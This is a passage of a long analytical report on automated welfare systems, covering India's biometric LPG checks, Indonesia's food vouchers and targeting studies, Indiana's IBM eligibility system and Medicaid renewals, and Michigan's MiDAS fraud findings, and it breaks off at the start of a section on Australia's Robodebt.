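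Other economists object that much of the fall in the number of recipients comes from wrongly excluding eligible people, and Banerjee writes that no independent study has cleanly separated this exclusion from real savings. That is true of the national totals, but the Jharkhand experiment did measure both for one programme. The petroleum ministry says the checks remove duplicate and ineligible connections, and that the subsidy can't last unless it goes only to genuine customers. Both claims may well be true, but the checks could still have excluded eligible households.

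The official totals also leave out the burden on people who go through the checks. Mudliar (2026), in *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency*, found that labourers in rural Rajasthan whose fingerprints the ration-shop machine rejects often send their children to scan instead. Official records that Mudliar obtained show children from poor households doing a disproportionate share of the scans, and some miss several days of school a month to do so. Families also pay to keep a phone number active in case the shop needs to send a password.

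### The gas rule of October 2026

By 2026 the oil companies were again selling household cylinders below the market price, at Rs 942 in Delhi from June, and the government was making up their losses later, according to Outlook Business' *LPG revenue loss for state retailers narrows to ₹188 per cylinder* (2026). This restored the price gap that had made diversion profitable, and the government has turned to identity checks to prevent diversion.

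The push began in earnest in March, during a gas shortage caused by war in West Asia. Critics at Moneylife wrote in *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG* (2026) that the crisis gave the government a new justification for a requirement it had been trying to impose for years. The companies set a deadline of 16 August, then extended it by a week because of long queues, according to The Hitavada's *Final call for LPG e-KYC; Deadline ends today* (2026).

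The ministry announced on 19 September that from 1 October only customers who had passed a biometric Aadhaar check could book refills at the subsidised price. IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026) gives the terms. Customers can do the check at home on a phone app, at the distributor's shop or with the deliveryman. Anyone who declines can register to buy gas at the market price, in 5-kilo or 10-kilo cylinders if the local distributor has them. The subsidy was then worth about Rs 210 on a standard cylinder.

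This is gentler than what Jharkhand did with rice, because a family that fails the check can still buy gas at a higher price, and most customers need to pass only once. But News On AIR's *Govt Clarifies LPG Biometric Aadhaar Authentication Required Only for Unauthenticated Customers* (2026) reported that the ministry said in March that poor families in the Ujjwala scheme must repeat the check every financial year to get their extra subsidy. That subsidy now covers four cylinders a year, down from nine, according to Business Today's *LPG users, here's why you shouldn't miss the August 16 e-KYC deadline* (2026). CEEW's *Subsidised, Not Sustained* (2026) found that Ujjwala households use only 4.8 cylinders a year, while a family that cooked only with gas would need seven or eight.

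It isn't clear how much diversion the rule can stop. It should remove accounts that don't belong to a real customer. But a one-time check doesn't show who receives each cylinder afterward, and a deliveryman can still offer a verified customer a little money for gas she wasn't going to use. The 2013 transfer scheme made that trade much less attractive by ending the subsidized price at the point of sale.

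By 19 September about 274 million customers, almost 90 per cent of the total, had passed the check, and roughly 30 million had not. If each of those 30 million bought five cylinders a year and lost the subsidy, the government would save around Rs 32 billion annually at September's rate. The count of completed checks dates from before the rule began, so it does not measure the rule's effects. The oil companies' sales records could show how many of the 30 million accounts stopped ordering, but not how many of those belonged to real families.

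## Indonesia: from rice shared out by village leaders to electronic vouchers

Indian ration dealers mostly sold the grain they diverted. Indonesian village leaders lost some rice too, but they gave much of the supply to neighbours who were not on the official list. In 2017 the government began replacing the rice with money on debit cards, which leaders could not share out. A lottery decided which of 105 districts would switch in 2018, so researchers could measure how the switch affected people on and off the list.

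### How leaders shared the rice

The rice programme began in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and cost about $1.5 billion a year. By 2012 it covered 17.5 million poor households, each entitled to buy 15 kilos a month at about a fifth of the market price. The central government delivered the rice to a local pick-up point and had little control after that. The village head typically appointed someone to fetch and distribute the rice and collect the payments. An average village had 336 listed households and about five tonnes of rice to distribute each month.

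Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, found that 63 per cent of households not on the eligibility list had bought the subsidised rice in the previous two months. Listed households got less than their ration and paid 42 per cent more than the official price, so they received about a third of the subsidy meant for them. Part of the extra charge paid for trucks and storage, which the central government did not cover.

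Leaders had reasons to share the rice besides kindness. Most village heads are elected, and they live among the people left off the list. In 2008 more than 2,000 village officials refused to help with a national cash programme after protests about errors in its list, and some village heads resigned.

The government first tried telling people their rights. It sent listed households cards stating their entitlement in 378 villages, chosen at random from 572. The subsidy these households received rose by 26 per cent. Unlisted households, including poor ones, got no less, so the gain came from rice that had been going missing. From 2014 the government sent such cards to all listed households nationwide, but village leaders kept sharing out the rice.

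### A card that leaders could not divide

By 2018 the ration was 10 kilos of free rice, worth about Rp 97,000 ($7). The voucher replaced it with Rp 110,000 a month, loaded onto a debit card in the name of an adult woman in the household. She could spend it on rice or eggs but not withdraw it as cash.

She used the card at a small private shop that had registered as an agent of a state-owned bank. The shop's card reader took the money from her voucher account over the mobile network, and banking rules required the shopkeeper to check that she was the person named on the card. The government assigned one bank to each district, and the card worked only at that bank's agents. The government wanted at least two agents in every village. Nearly every village had at least one, but some never got a second, so many women had little or no choice of seller.

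A village leader can divide a 50-kilo sack of rice among a dozen families but can't easily divide a debit card. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2023) add in *Electronic Food Vouchers* that, with vouchers, leaders no longer met recipients as part of the job. Suppose a village head could get Rp 20,000 a month from one woman and Rp 60,000 from another by threatening to shut them out of village events, and that approaching either woman takes Rp 30,000 worth of time and trouble. A head who hands out rice meets both women anyway, so both lose part of their ration. When a shop serves them instead, only the second is worth approaching.

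If this is right, most people should receive the full amount and a few should lose a lot. The survey results fit the first part. In 81 per cent of the months in which households in voucher districts got any aid, they reported receiving exactly Rp 110,000. In the rice districts, recipients got close to the full ration in only 24 per cent of months. The experiment didn't test the bargaining explanation, and shopkeepers may instead have been under less pressure to share than village heads were.

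### What changed in a village

The government had money to convert only some of the 105 districts to vouchers in 2018. The lottery gave 42 of them vouchers that year, and the other 63 kept receiving rice until 2019. The districts had 53 million people, about a fifth of Indonesia's population, and all but three kept to the schedule. In March 2019 the national household survey asked families what they had received.

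Banerjee and colleagues did not have the final list of recipients, so they used the scores behind it, which came from a 2015 survey of 28 million households. Enumerators recorded details such as education and possessions, and a formula used these to predict how well off each household was, a method called a *proxy means test*. The researchers treated the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of the population as the programme's target. About three-quarters of these households were on the official list in 2017, compared with 6 per cent of the rest.

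The next table applies the study's averages to a village of 100 households, of which 25 are in the target group.

| | Rice | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Target group (25 households): number getting any aid | 17 | 14 |
| Target group: total aid per month | Rp 730,000 | Rp 1,070,000 |
| Everyone else (75 households): number getting any aid | 22 | 11 |
| Everyone else: total aid per month | Rp 690,000 | Rp 500,000 |

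The target group received 46 per cent more aid, and its share of the total rose from about half to about two-thirds. Other households received 28 per cent less. The number of households receiving any aid fell by 14, and 11 of those were outside the target group.

The vouchers moved aid from some villagers to others but did not reduce the amount that failed to reach households. In both groups of districts, households reported receiving about 59 per cent of what the government had meant to pay out. People under-report benefits in surveys, so the true gap may be smaller, but there is no sign that the vouchers narrowed it.

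Recipients rated the shops' rice about a third better than the old rice, which had often been dusty, discoloured and full of stones. About 65 per cent of shopkeepers bought their rice entirely from private suppliers. Delivering rice cost 4.1 per cent of the value of the benefits, while running the vouchers cost 2.1 per cent, or 0.7 per cent counting only the card readers that shops wouldn't otherwise have had.

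Sending money instead of rice had no clear effect on rice prices on average, but they rose by 3.5 per cent in the remotest quarter of villages. The increase cost a typical household there about Rp 6,500 a month, roughly half of the target group's average gain. A family in one of these villages that was not on the list of recipients could lose its share of the free rice and also pay more for the rice it bought.

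### The fall in poverty

Among the poorest 15 per cent of households by score, the share below the poverty line was 21 per cent in the rice districts and 4.3 points lower in the voucher districts. That difference of a fifth looks too large for the sums involved. The target group's extra aid came to about 1 per cent of the poverty line for a family of four. Even a household that went from the average rice share, worth Rp 67,000, to a full voucher gained about 3 per cent of the line. A fifth of the poor would have had to be just below the line for so little money to lift them over it.

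Allowing for the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 1 point to 8, and it is probably nearer the bottom of that range. Poverty very likely fell, since the poorest households received much more aid and better rice, but 20 per cent is an unreliable figure for planning another programme.

### When the list leaves out the poor

Most of the losses were corrections, because they fell on comfortable families who were never entitled to the rice. When the researchers ranked households by actual spending instead of by score, the poorest tenth still gained, and the biggest losers were between the middle and the top of the range.

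Banerjee and colleagues also report that only 13 per cent of the target households that received nothing under the voucher were below the poverty line. That figure leaves out poor households outside the target group, which includes only households with low scores. In the rice districts, 9.8 per cent of all households were poor, and only 18 per cent of the target group were. In the village of 100, that makes about ten poor households, with four or five of them in the target group. The formula had scored the other five or so as better off, or the enumerators had never surveyed them.

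Some of these families may only have been having a bad month, and some got vouchers anyway. But a poor family off the list might have received a few kilos of rice from the village head in 2017 and nothing in 2019. The average for the poor rose because poor families on the list gained more than poor families off it lost. Those off the list lost out every month until it was next revised, which normally happened every three years. Applying to be added was now their main way into the programme, because the village head no longer had rice to give them.

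The study doesn't show how many families were in this position, but it found that widows were less likely to get the voucher than the rice, compared with otherwise similar households. So leaders had been using at least some of their discretion to help people whom the formula didn't favour. Whether that made the old system fairer depends on how good local judgment is, which many of the same researchers had tested a decade earlier.

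### Letting villagers rank their neighbours

In 2008 and 2009 the government gave a one-off payment of Rp 30,000 (about $3) to some of the households in 640 small neighbourhoods. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) randomised the method of choosing households in each neighbourhood. In a third of the neighbourhoods, survey workers recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike, and a formula used these to predict its spending. Togo later used phone records and machine learning for a similar purpose.

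In another third of the neighbourhoods, residents chose the recipients at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the richest household and the other for the poorest. He held up cards with two families' names, asked which was better off, and pinned them to the string. He added the other cards one by one until every household had a place. The poorest got the money, up to a quota that nobody in the room knew. In the remaining neighbourhoods, residents ranked the households and the government then applied the formula to those at the bottom.

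The researchers had already surveyed what households spent, so they could check the choices against a poverty line of about $2 a day.

| | Formula | Residents' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Poor households left out | 52 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Better-off households included | 18 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Complaints in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 |
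| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 |

The formula was slightly more accurate than the residents, though the difference in the overall error rate was only weakly significant. Most of the residents' extra mistakes were about households close to the poverty line, and they were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a larger programme, they found no significant difference between the methods in how much it would reduce poverty. The combined method was as inaccurate as the residents' ranking and less popular, and it cost more than either of the others.

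Both methods missed about half of the poor. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because consumption surveys contain errors too, but the formula that decides who gets a voucher is imprecise even when enumerators have just collected the data.

The meetings lasted an hour and 40 minutes on average, and residents got tired as they went on. They ranked the first few households more accurately than the formula did, but the last ones less accurately. But residents disagreed with the formula mainly about what counts as poverty. At the same level of spending, they ranked a widow's household as poorer than others, by about ten places in a hundred. They also treated large families as better off than their spending per person implied, presumably because a big household can share a stove and a roof.

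Some of these choices count as errors if poverty is defined as low spending, but they aren't obviously wrong. A widow who spends as much as her neighbour this month may be selling her jewellery to do it, and has less chance of earning more next year. People's ratings of their own poverty matched the residents' rankings better than the formula's.

### Did leaders favour their relatives?

Alatas and colleagues tested the usual objection to local choice, that powerful families will take the money, by limiting half of the meetings to at most seven people picked by the neighbourhood head. These closed meetings were no less accurate than the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be chosen in the open meetings than under the formula. In the closed meetings they were less than 3 points less likely to be chosen, a difference that could be due to chance.

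That is encouraging, but the prize was $3, an outside facilitator ran the meeting, and nobody had had time to learn how to manipulate it. None of this was true of village heads dividing rice every month. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues used a survey of 400 villages to study programmes that had been running for years. Compared with equally well-off neighbours, village officials and their relatives were 3 percentage points more likely to get the subsidised rice, 5 points more likely to get cash aid and 8 points more likely to get free health insurance. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 or 7 points less likely to get each benefit.

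The researchers estimated that ending the officials' advantage would raise the programmes' benefit to society by about half of one per cent, while collecting better data for the formula would raise it by more than twenty times as much. The estimate probably understates favouritism in the rice programme, because the study recorded who received rice but not how much. If a village head gave a cousin ten kilos and every other family four, the difference would not have shown up in the data. Still, the officials were on average only 9 per cent richer than other people, so even substantial favouritism wouldn't have sent much aid to the rich.

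Local judgment therefore did better in the meetings than it had in the sharing of the rice, where 29 per cent of the households outside the target group got something. One likely reason is that the meetings forced residents to choose, since the poorest would get the whole payment and the rest nothing, while a village head could avoid the argument by giving everyone a little rice. A government could in principle keep the card, which households can't split, and let villagers choose some of the recipients. Alatas and colleagues suggested something similar in 2012, with the formula drawing up the list and residents adding very poor households that it had missed. The voucher experiment didn't include this approach.

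### The list in 2026

The voucher programme continued and from 2020 covered a wider range of food. Its list of recipients is still inaccurate. The planning ministry, Bappenas (2025), put the average accuracy of the four main aid programmes at 41.5 per cent in 2023, against a target of 57 per cent. In February 2026 the social affairs minister told parliament that about 45 per cent of family cash aid and food aid was mistargeted, according to Ombudsman RI's *Ketika Bantuan Sosial Tak Sampai ke yang Berhak*.

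A formula of this kind could produce most of the minister's 45 per cent without any corruption. In the 2012 study, about 41 per cent of the households that the formula chose were above the poverty line, even though the data were fresh and no village head was involved. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may not count errors in the same way.

The government is now merging its records into a single national list. Setkab's *Gov’t Enforces National Single Data to Fix Social Aid Distribution* describes a trial that found 1.9 million ineligible recipients and some eligible people who had been left off. Bappenas also wants to use AI to stop people from faking or swapping identities. That could keep a stranger from using someone else's card, but it wouldn't help a poor family missing from the list. Such a family can propose itself through an official website or app (RRI, *Digital Social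 Protection System Updated to Improve Aid Accuracy*, 2026), but only if it knows the procedure exists.

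## Indiana: replacing caseworkers with call centres and software

The reforms in India and Indonesia changed how governments delivered benefits or checked who was collecting them. In 2007 the US state of Indiana began automating an earlier step, the paperwork for getting onto a welfare programme and staying on it. IBM's call centres and website replaced local caseworkers in about two-thirds of the state's counties. Indiana abandoned the system two years later, after it had caused many people to lose their benefits.

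### What the caseworkers did

The change covered three programmes for people on low incomes. SNAP, formerly called food stamps, gives households a card for buying groceries. TANF pays cash to very poor families with children, and Medicaid pays medical bills. The federal government provides much of the money, and the states run the programmes.

Recipients must periodically prove that they still qualify, which officials call *recertification* or renewal. Indiana required this every six months for TANF, every six to twelve months for SNAP and every twelve months for Medicaid. Each family had a local caseworker who guided them through the forms in person.

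Governor Mitch Daniels said Indiana had "America's worst welfare system" and complained of errors, fraud and waste. State officials also thought that personal relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes one such case, in which a caseworker colluded with members of an Indianapolis church congregation to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash.

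But Indiana's caseworkers didn't hand out the food or the money, so they couldn't skim from each family every month, as ration shops could in Jharkhand. The state's SNAP error rates in 2007 were slightly above the national average but below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. Automation therefore had little theft by officials to stop, and it mainly took away the caseworkers' help.

Saving money was probably also a motive. Virginia Eubanks, a critic of the project, pointed out in The Nation that Indiana's welfare rolls had fallen by only 6 per cent in the ten years after the federal welfare reform of 1996, compared with 58 per cent nationally.

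### The new system

In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The system reached 12 counties in October 2007 and another 47 in March and May 2008. By then it covered 59 of the state's 92 counties and 48 per cent of its caseload.

The state, not the software, still made the final decision on each case. The software split cases into tasks and queued them, so someone who rang twice spoke to two different operators, neither of whom knew the family. IBM also wanted every record in electronic form, so clients had to resubmit documents that their county office already held on paper.

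Wu and Meyer, drawing partly on a book by Eubanks, report that the call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009. A single missing document was enough for a denial. Some workers were so far behind that they recommended early denials to make their processing times look better.

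### Sheila Perdue's renewal

Sheila Perdue, who has severe nerve damage in both ears, had been getting food stamps and Medicaid for three or four years when the agency told her to renew in December 2007. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) sets out her account of what happened next, which the state did not contest.

She was on time for a required telephone interview but had trouble hearing the interviewer. She asked to do it in person, and the interviewer said she couldn't. She then took her papers to one of the agency's help centres and asked for help with the forms, but nobody helped her, so she filled them in as well as she could and handed them in. Months later, according to the ACLU of Indiana, which sued on her behalf, she received a notice saying that she would lose her benefits for "failure to cooperate" in establishing her eligibility.

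The agency sent each applicant a checklist of required documents, which could run to 20 or 30 items, according to the ACLU. If anything was missing at the deadline, the agency ended the benefit and sent a notice with a standard phrase, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", that did not name the missing document. Perdue could not tell whether the agency lacked a bank statement, had lost one she had handed in, or was counting the telephone interview against her. A caseworker with her file could have told her. The notice accused her only of not cooperating, whereas Michigan later used computers to accuse claimants of fraud.

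The court held that the notices violated the constitutional right to due process. The state had argued that the checklist and the notice together told people enough, but the court said that leaving applicants to deduce the reason for a denial was "no process at all". People who don't know why they lost a benefit can't prepare an appeal, and many will assume the government got it right.

The court did not order the state to bring back caseworkers. The agency had to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants but could choose which ones. It could also keep denying food stamps to people who had not completed the process, even if they had not refused to. Someone who misses an interview because they are in hospital can therefore lose their food stamps, just like someone who refuses to answer questions.

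*Caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013) describes an eighty-year-old who lost her Medicaid after she did not ring the agency while in hospital with heart failure, and a nun who missed an interview because she was playing the church organ. Eubanks also wrote that the state had denied services to more than 700,000 people in three years. Like the Indian government's savings claims, that figure doesn't show how many of the people affected were eligible.

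### How the contract ended

For more than a year, officials thought the project was going well. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) records that in May 2008 the head of the welfare agency, Mitch Roob, told legislators that the state was serving more people, faster, than ever before. In October a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten. The recession drove up applications across the state, which probably helped to hide the problem, because the number of recipients could rise even while the new system was turning people away.

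In March 2009 Roob's successor sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits and documents filed in the wrong category. That summer federal Medicaid officials warned the state that it was breaking their rules. In September the state decided to move eligibility decisions back to local offices. It ended the contract in December, 36 months after signing it, having spent $437 million.

The state and IBM sued each other. IBM could point to the recession, to serious floods in 2008 and to the eleven times the state had added to its work. The trial judge sided mostly with IBM in 2012 but blamed both parties for "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition", as Law360 (2012) reported. The state's Supreme Court overruled him four years later and held that IBM's failures, taken together, had broken the contract.

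The case ended with the Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), which left IBM owing the state $78.2 million. The court reached this figure by subtracting what the state owed IBM for equipment and other fees from the state's $128 million in damages. Nearly all of the damages were for the extra cost of moving to the replacement system, which needed more staff and office space. One judge dissented because IBM had never agreed to provide the extra staff and space. The money went to the state, which had chosen to remove the caseworkers, and not to the people who had lost benefits.

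### Enrolment in the automated counties

Because the rollout stopped partway, Wu and Meyer could use it as a natural experiment. They compared the 59 automated counties with 31 of the other 33, leaving out the two most populous, which were unlike anywhere else in the state. They linked welfare records on nearly 3 million people to tax data.

The automated counties were smaller, poorer and more rural than the others. But SNAP enrolment in the two groups had followed similar trends for 18 years, through recessions and changes to the programme, and their unemployment rates stayed close after 2007. A comparison with counties just across the state border gave very similar results for SNAP.

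| | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between renewals | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Enrolment one year after automation | −15 per cent | −24 per cent | −4 per cent |
| Enrolment four years after the system ended | −3 per cent (could be chance) | no difference | −2 per cent |
| Three-year average among people who were already in all three programmes | −4 per cent | −12 per cent | no change |

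All the figures below the top row are differences from the counties that kept their caseworkers.

The people in the bottom row were in all three programmes at once. They dropped out of TANF most often and kept their Medicaid, so the difference in dropout must come mostly from the programmes themselves, rather than from TANF families being the poorest and perhaps the least able to cope with a call centre. TANF recipients had to renew most often and report every change in income in between, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. Medicaid recipients renewed once a year, and hospitals had a financial reason to help them do it.

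The falls in SNAP and TANF are well established, but the evidence for a lasting fall in Medicaid is weaker. Wu and Meyer stress that Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2 per cent lower four years after the system ended, when their measurements stopped. However, IBM's system reached counties in blocks, and when the researchers allowed for that, the Medicaid effect was no longer statistically significant.

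Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM did not handle. Enrolment in one of them, a federal disability benefit called SSI, fell by 2 to 3 per cent in the automated counties. They suggest, plausibly, that people heard less about other benefits once they had no caseworker. The fall could also mean that enrolment in these counties was diverging from enrolment elsewhere for some other reason, and a divergence of that size would be enough to explain all of the lasting Medicaid loss.

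Indiana introduced websites and phone lines, handed the work to a private company, used poorly trained operators and became less tolerant of mistakes, all at the same time. The study measures the combined effect of these changes, so it is evidence about a badly run system without caseworkers and provides little evidence about online forms in general.

### Hurdles at the start and hurdles at renewal

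Wu and Meyer found that people who joined SNAP in the automated counties had earlier incomes 8.9 per cent lower than joiners would have had without automation, and were 6.7 per cent more likely to be disabled. The applicants who no longer got in were therefore the better-off ones. But people who left SNAP also had incomes 7.9 per cent lower than leavers otherwise would have had, and were 5.1 per cent more likely to be disabled, so at renewal the system was removing people who needed the benefit more.

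Economists have two theories about hurdles of this kind. One is that they discourage people who don't need the benefit much, such as a builder who expects to find work next month and decides that a few weeks of groceries aren't worth an hour on hold. The other is that they shut out the people who need it most, such as a disabled woman who reads poorly and has run out of phone credit. Wu and Meyer argue that both happen, the first mostly when people apply and the second mostly when they renew. Many first-time applicants are like the builder. By renewal, people like him have found work and left the programme, and most of those still enrolled have lasting problems.

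An average across all recipients would not show this. Suppose 100 people apply for a benefit, 50 of them very poor, and another 100 come up for renewal, 80 of them very poor. The new system deters 20 of the better-off applicants and cuts off 12 of the very poor at renewal. The number of recipients falls from 200 to 168, and the share who are very poor rises from 65 to 70 per cent. An official who looked only at the share would conclude that the money was now better targeted, although 12 very poor people had lost the benefit. Indiana's figures showed a similar pattern, with the average income of people on SNAP falling by 2.8 per cent.

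Some of the people the system deterred probably didn't qualify. The share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, though these data can't be split by county.

The finding that new entrants were poorer may also partly reflect how they were counted. Someone wrongly cut off in March who got back on in May counts as a new entrant. If the people cut off were poorer than average, their return would make new entrants look poorer even if the system had deterred no better-off applicants. New enrolment did fall in all three programmes, so the hurdles kept some people out, but the figures may overstate how well they screened out the better-off. The result at renewal doesn't have this problem. It is clearest for SNAP and noisier for TANF and Medicaid.

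### The date of an interview

Renewal can cut people off even when the system works properly. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2020) studied about 40,000 SNAP renewals in San Francisco between 2014 and 2016. Each household had to complete an interview by the end of the month in which its benefit was due to expire. Officials spread appointments across the month by going down a list of case numbers, so which households got a late date was effectively random.

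A household that missed an appointment early in the month had more than three weeks to arrange another, but one with a late appointment might have only a few days. Households with appointments at the end of the month were 11 percentage points, or 22 per cent, less likely to renew. Because the date of an appointment doesn't affect whether a family is poor, the gap represents households that would have kept their benefit with more time.

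They lost nearly $600 each on average over the following year. Three-quarters were soon back on the programme, some after missing as little as a week, but the other quarter stayed off for at least a year and lost up to about $2,000 per person. In the version published in 2021, Homonoff and Somerville add that the households that dropped out were as needy as the average recipient, so the deadline wasn't filtering out the better-off.

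The interview is meant to help recipients fill in the forms and find the right documents, and it doesn't decide whether a family qualifies. But federal rules require it at least once a year, so families who miss it lose their food money.

Most of these interviews were by phone, as in Indiana. Homonoff and Somerville cite earlier studies in which phone interviews and online case management increased enrolment. San Francisco's households could also walk into an office and be interviewed on the spot, which Perdue couldn't do.

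### Renewing people from existing records

A government can avoid most of these losses by not asking for the paperwork. In an automatic renewal, which Medicaid officials call *ex parte*, the agency checks a person's eligibility against records the government already holds, and contacts the person only if those records aren't enough to decide.

According to *More than numbers* (Smith, 2026), Indiana automatically renewed between 49,000 and 57,000 people a month from March to August 2025. The number fell to about 20,000 a month from September and to 11,201 in March 2026. Of the cases due for renewal from September to December, the state closed 36 to 40 per cent because of missing paperwork and found fewer than 9 per cent ineligible.

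Renewing more people automatically could reduce the number who lose their cover because they don't return a form in time. In a month when 110,000 people are due to renew, suppose three in ten of those who get a form don't return it in time. If the state renews 50,000 people automatically, 18,000 of the other 60,000 lose their cover. If it renews only 11,000 automatically, nearly 30,000 people lose theirs.

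This doesn't prove that the drop in automatic renewals caused Indiana's losses, because the state was tightening its rules at the same time. The agency would say only that verification had become "more stringent". Some people who didn't reply had moved away or found other insurance. But of the more than 57,000 people whose cover the state moved to end in September 2025, about 55 per cent were back on Medicaid within a year, and nearly 20,000 had sent in information before the closure took effect.

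For children, the state has gone further in the other direction. In 2025 it began sending renewal forms that families must return. Klemann (2026) reported that about 174,000 fewer children had cover in April 2026 than in January 2025. The 20 per cent fall was the steepest in the country.

Some of the complaints are much like those of 2008. A woman who helps claimants told Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid* (2026) about people who had documents stamped with the date of submission and a letter ending their Medicaid for not submitting them. She blamed understaffed offices, not the workers.

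The savings have been modest. Mitch Roob, who is running the agency again, presented its accounts in August 2026. Medicaid enrolment had fallen by 23 per cent since January 2025 but spending by only 2 per cent, according to the Indiana Capital Chronicle. Rising medical costs explain some of the difference, but the people who left probably had not cost much.

Automatic renewal won't work for everyone, because government records can be out of date or miss cash earnings and recent household changes. But Indiana asks for some information that is already in its own files. Smith describes a 36-year-old man who takes medication for chronic pain and lost his cover because he hadn't answered a request to prove that he lived in the state. He says he never received the request, and learned he had lost his cover when he tried to fill a prescription. His state representative pointed out that the motor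 vehicle bureau could have confirmed his address.

Over the next 18 months, Indiana plans to make people renew their Medicaid more often and to check more of what they report, according to the Indiana Capital Chronicle. Kelly (2026) reported in *Indiana’s Medicaid rolls shed people and costs. But what is the price?* that from 2027 up to 470,000 adults will also have to show that they are working or studying. These changes would make Medicaid more like TANF, the programme with the most frequent checks, which lost the largest share of its recipients under IBM.

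## Michigan, Australia and South Africa: accusations, debts and refusals issued by data matching

Indiana sent people notices saying that they had failed to cooperate. Michigan, Australia and South Africa used *data matching*, which means comparing a claimant's record with other databases and acting on the differences. A mismatch could lead to a fraud penalty in Michigan, a debt in Australia or a refused grant in South Africa.

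Most of the evidence on these systems comes from audits, public inquiries and court cases. Auditors can reopen old decisions, count the wrong ones and often work out the cause. But there is no comparison group, so the error rates below don't show how many mistakes officials would have made on the same claims.

### Michigan: discrepancies treated as fraud

In 2013 Michigan began processing unemployment insurance claims with a $47 million computer system called MiDAS. It compared what claimants had reported with federal, state and employer records, and the state treated discrepancies as fraud. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents poor claimants, wrote in *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* (2020) that the program did not distinguish lies from honest mistakes, worked from incomplete data, and sent automatic notices that led people to admit to fraud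 without meaning to.

One error came from dividing employers' quarterly wage reports evenly across the weeks, when claimants report their earnings week by week. A welder who earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have been working for $600 a week while he claimed.

Michigan law set the fraud penalty at four times the overpayment, so a claimant who had received $1,000 too much owed $5,000 plus interest if the state called it fraud. Some demands reached $187,000. The state took the money from wages, bank accounts and tax refunds, and Gilman links the demands to evictions, bankruptcies and suicides.

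Michigan made about five times as many fraud accusations with MiDAS as with the previous system. In 2015 officials were still saying that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). The fivefold rise could mean that the system had become much better at catching fraud or that it was accusing large numbers of innocent people.

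### Which findings the 93 per cent covers

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015. Claimants' advocates, local reporters and Congressman Sander Levin kept pressing the agency, and it reviewed some of the old cases with the US Department of Labor. In December 2016 it announced that 93 per cent of the findings it had checked were wrong.

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that its system had flagged between October 2013 and August 2015, and cleared the claimant of fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided these cases alone (Associated Press, 2017). People often quote the 93% figure as if it covered everyone Michigan accused, but it covers only the 22,427 cases.

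The agency then reviewed the rest, including cases in which an investigator had taken over from the computer. It published the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The totals cover only cases that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
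| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | about 70 per cent |

The best estimate of MiDAS's error rate is therefore about 70 per cent overall, and 85 per cent for findings that no person had looked at. The 93 per cent figure is accurate for the first batch but too high for all the findings together.

Investigators may have helped to halve the error rate, but the computer chose which cases to send them, so the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Investigators also relied on the same faulty averaging of wages over a quarter. In an earlier progress report (2017), the agency said that it had reversed 47.5 per cent of the staff-handled cases checked so far, and that 72 per cent of those reversals came from this averaging. About a third of the staff-handled cases it had checked by then therefore rested on a method that the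 US Department of Labor did not allow.

The agency said that in most of its reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with the averaging figure, since averaged wages can't show that anyone was overpaid in a particular week. Both could be true if real overpayments were more common in the fully automated cases, which made up most of the reversals. Either way, the penalty was for fraud, which most of these people had not committed.

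The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many people whose findings it reversed got nothing back because they had not yet paid anything. In the first batch, refunds came to $5.4 million for 2,571 people, about $2,100 each, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The agency kept using MiDAS, with a person confirming each fraud finding. In 2019 the governor put Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who had helped expose the scandal, in charge of the agency, according to Bridge Michigan.

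### Australia: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australia made the same averaging error as Michigan, but over a whole year instead of a quarter. Its scheme, now known as Robodebt, looked for past overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The welfare department divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the department recalculated the benefit from the averaged figure and claimed the supposed overpayment as a debt.

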